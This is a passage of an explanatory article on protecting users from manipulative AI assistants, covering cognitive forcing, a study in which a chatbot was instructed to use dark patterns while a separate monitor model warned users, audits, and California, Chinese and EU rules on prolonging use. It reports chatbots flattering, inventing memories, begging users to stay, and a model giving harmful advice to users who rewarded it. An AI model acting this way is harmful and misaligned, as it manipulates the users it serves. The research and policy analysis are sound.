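Researchers have also tested cognitive forcing, which interrupts people so that they reason about a question instead of automatically accepting the AI's answer. For example, an interface can make them commit to their own answer before it shows the AI's. De Jong reports that Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) reduced overreliance on average with cognitive forcing, though people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. The most effective designs were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

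Newer results are mixed. In a 2025 experiment by de Jong and three colleagues, people engaged with cognitive forcing when they felt able to work out the answer, and otherwise relied on the AI. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which three forms of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric assessments of violence risk. Like hedged wording, cognitive forcing can make people pause, but it can't give them knowledge they lack.

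A user can measure how much weight she gives an assistant's advice, without special software, by writing down her own answer before she asks. If she would put $2,000 toward a loan, the assistant suggests $4,000 and she settles on $3,500, she has moved three-quarters of the way to its suggestion, a weight of 0.75. If she records such cases, and the outcomes when she learns them, she can see whether moving that far usually improves on her first answer.

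The habit takes time, and de Jong doubts that people will keep it up in workplaces that reward speed, especially when a rival product offers the same help without the delay. An expert who can judge the advice directly may find the habit tedious. People may also learn to answer a repeated prompt without thinking, or reflect only when prompted. Most of the evidence comes from single sessions, so it isn't enough to establish how serious these problems are.

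### Training and warnings

Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared training people beforehand with warning them during a conversation. They had 150 American adults use a GPT-4o chatbot to plan a week in Paris and research a presentation on social media. At 10 of its 28 turns, the chatbot had instructions to use a dark pattern, such as a hollow compliment, a made-up memory or a biased description of a product. A separate model monitored the conversation in every group. In two groups, when it detected a dark pattern, an animated dog barked and a message appeared with the name of the suspected tactic and a question about it.

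The researchers measured how often people followed the chatbot's suggestion after a dark pattern, and how often they clicked a flag to report one.

| What participants received | Followed the suggestion | Flagged the dark pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing on the tactics beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing, and had to write an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning they could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
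| Warning they had to answer in writing | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible warning reduced compliance by a statistically significant amount. With 30 people in each group, its true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 28 percentage points. The briefings may also have worked, since compliance was about 12 points lower in those groups, but the experiment was too small to be sure. It also couldn't show whether making people write a reply weakened the warning.

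The warnings clearly helped with one choice, in which the chatbot praised a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than a nearby alternative. Half the people without any help chose that hotel, compared with 13 percent of those who could dismiss the warnings. Most of the other measured choices are harder to interpret. If a chatbot compliments someone's taste and then suggests a good museum, the person loses nothing by going, so lower compliance could mean either better judgement or general suspicion.

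Four in five participants never flagged a dark pattern, and the warnings didn't increase how much manipulation people reported noticing. People may resist a suggestion without being able to name the tactic behind it. Those who had warnings may also have seen no point in flagging a message that had already triggered one.

People who could dismiss the monitor's warnings got about 13 on average, including 4 at turns where the researchers hadn't planned a dark pattern. Some of those turns may have contained an unplanned one. But if a third of the warnings are false, people may learn to ignore them, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research showing that repeated warnings lose their effect. Varying a warning's appearance slows this decline.

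There is more evidence that training people to spot manipulation works outside chatbots. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, which found that exposing people to weakened forms of manipulation helped them tell reliable from unreliable information without making them distrust everything. In five other studies, training against emotional manipulation helped people recognise it, but they got better at telling true from false only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Most of this work used static posts or articles, so people didn't have to look for tactics while doing another task, such as planning a holiday.

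Software that monitors an assistant can help only if the user has reason to trust the monitor. Poonsiriwong and colleagues kept their monitor separate from the chatbot so that it wouldn't depend on the company being checked. They also chose a model that anyone can download, because a future version might run on the user's own device and keep her conversations private. The version they tested, however, ran on the researchers' servers. A faulty monitor can also steer people away from accurate answers.

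Break reminders are simpler because they don't have to detect anything. A well-timed reminder should shorten visits the user no longer wants, as breaks do in the feed model. But it has no effect on visits that end before it appears, so the man who spends forty minutes on his phone in bed could use an assistant every night and never see a reminder set for two hours. A fair trial would randomly assign people different reminder intervals and ask them the next day whether they were glad they stopped.

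### Checks that need access or scale

Some differences are too small for one person to detect. If one version of an assistant ends 20 percent of replies with a hook and another ends 23 percent that way, a tester would need about 2,900 replies from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Independent auditors can collect samples of that size. The test of 1,200 farewells to companion apps was an independent audit, and it didn't require access to the companies' records.

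Auditors should test the product that people use, because a model without its system prompt may behave differently. Auditors who use scripted accounts can also miss behaviour aimed at a few people. For example, if their accounts all resembled the typical user, they would have found nothing wrong with the model that learned to give harmful advice only to the 2 percent of users who rewarded it.

A published system prompt would show whether the company had told the assistant to ask follow-up questions or act clingy. Outsiders could run the model with that prompt to see whether it explains how the assistant ends its replies in the app. Even an accurate prompt wouldn't show what the model learned in training, and outsiders would need some assurance that the company uses the prompt it publishes.

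The most revealing records would be those of the company's experiments on users, particularly experiments in which one version of an assistant brought people back more often while another solved more of their problems. If an auditor found that the company had released the first kind in 18 of 20 such cases, that would be better evidence of its motives than conversations could provide. It would also be worth knowing if the company had never measured whether it solved people's problems.

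### Rules on prolonging use

Lawmakers have begun to regulate some of these practices. The California Legislature's *CA SB243*, a law on companion chatbots, is in force. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the law requires "a clear and conspicuous notification to the user at least every three hours" during continuing interactions. The notice must remind the minor to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

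An earlier version of the law would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The final law does not include this requirement. Operators only have to tell adults that the chatbot is AI, and only if a reasonable person would otherwise mistake it for a human. Operators must start filing annual reports on July 1, 2027, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, but these go to the state's suicide prevention office and cover matters such as referrals to crisis services.

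China's rules address prolonged use more directly. They took effect on July 15, 2026, according to *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026). They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, question answering and work assistants are exempt unless they involve such interaction, so the rules wouldn't usually apply to advice about a car loan.

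Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) translates one practice banned in China as "excessively catering to users, inducing emotional dependency or addiction", where this damages users' real relationships. Providers also may not make replacing social contact or inducing dependence a goal of the service. When a user asks to leave, a provider must stop promptly and "must not obstruct exit through continued interaction". That wording seems to cover an AI companion that responds to a goodbye by begging the user to stay.

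The rules also require a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. In City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the full text, this reminder applies to everyone, although Latham & Watkins describe it as a duty toward users who show signs of dependence. The translation lists a separate duty to remind those users that they are talking to an AI. Providers must assess the safety of their services at launch and again when they reach 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover how long people use the service, so regulators will receive figures that companies elsewhere can keep private.

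On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the EU's 2005 law on unfair commercial practices. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that this proposal and the recent KIDS Act proposal, on protecting minors, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the new rules.

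According to National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act*, the proposal covers services whose design is "intended, or can reasonably be foreseen, to encourage compulsive or excessive use". These services would have to let users switch off autoplay, notifications unrelated to their own activity, rewards for regular logins, and features that simulate personal relationships. The KIDS Act would address addictive design on companion apps and general chatbots for minors, so of the two, only the Digital Fairness Act would let adults switch such features off.

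That list doesn't include teasers at the end of answers. The Commission's summary, in Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026), mentions "persistent prompts", but describes them as encouraging excessive spending. Whether a user could demand an assistant without teasers may therefore depend on how the final text defines these features.

### Cost, paternalism and enforcement

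Critics of such rules say they are expensive for small companies. *Regulating AI "Companion Chatbots"* notes that California's law has no minimum company size, so it can apply to a small developer whose app includes a companion. When China published a draft of its rules, Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* predicted a "major headache" for start-ups. But a timer and a working exit cost little. Audits are expensive, so lawmakers could reserve the most demanding ones for services with many users.

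The Commission estimates that its proposals would save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, notes that this includes the value of lost time. The figure covers the whole package, including subscription traps and misleading prices, so it is little help in judging whether rules on chatbots would be worth their cost.

Another objection is that such rules are paternalistic. An adult may enjoy a three-hour conversation with a companion and resent an official reminder to stop. This objection is weak against the Chinese rule on leaving, which protects the user's own decision because it applies only after she has asked to go. It is stronger against the ban on excessive catering, because officials have to decide how much is excessive. The same article forbids content that contradicts "socialist core values", which shows how a law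 meant to protect users can also give a government control over what chatbots say.

The EU's off switch leaves the choice to users, but critics there say it protects them too little. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* quotes the Belgian MEP Kathleen Van Brempt, who objects to "hiding an 'off' switch in the settings" and leaving responsibility with the user. Her group wants addictive features to stay off until users explicitly agree to them. Users would still have the same choice, and those who never open the settings would be protected. But companies would have a reason to nag users for permission, so the rule would have to limit how often they can ask.

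Enforcement may be the hardest problem. California's law doesn't explain how to apply its reasonable-person test, according to the law firm Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025). The EU proposal doesn't define when use becomes compulsive or excessive. China's rules cap fines at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which a large company could easily afford, though regulators can also order it to stop offering the service. The EU plans fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act*.

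National Law Review suggests that companies' own data could settle many disputes in the EU. If a company tested and refined a feature to increase the time users spend, it could hardly claim it hadn't foreseen the effect. Authorities also wouldn't have to prove that a breach was likely to distort the average consumer's decisions. But a company that expects regulators to read its experiments may stop recording inconvenient results, so the rule would work better with a duty to keep records.

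Rules about visible conduct are easier to enforce than rules about purpose. An inspector can say goodbye to a companion chatbot 200 times and count how often it tries to keep her from leaving. To prove that the provider set out to make people dependent, she would need to see its training rewards, its targets and the results of its experiments.
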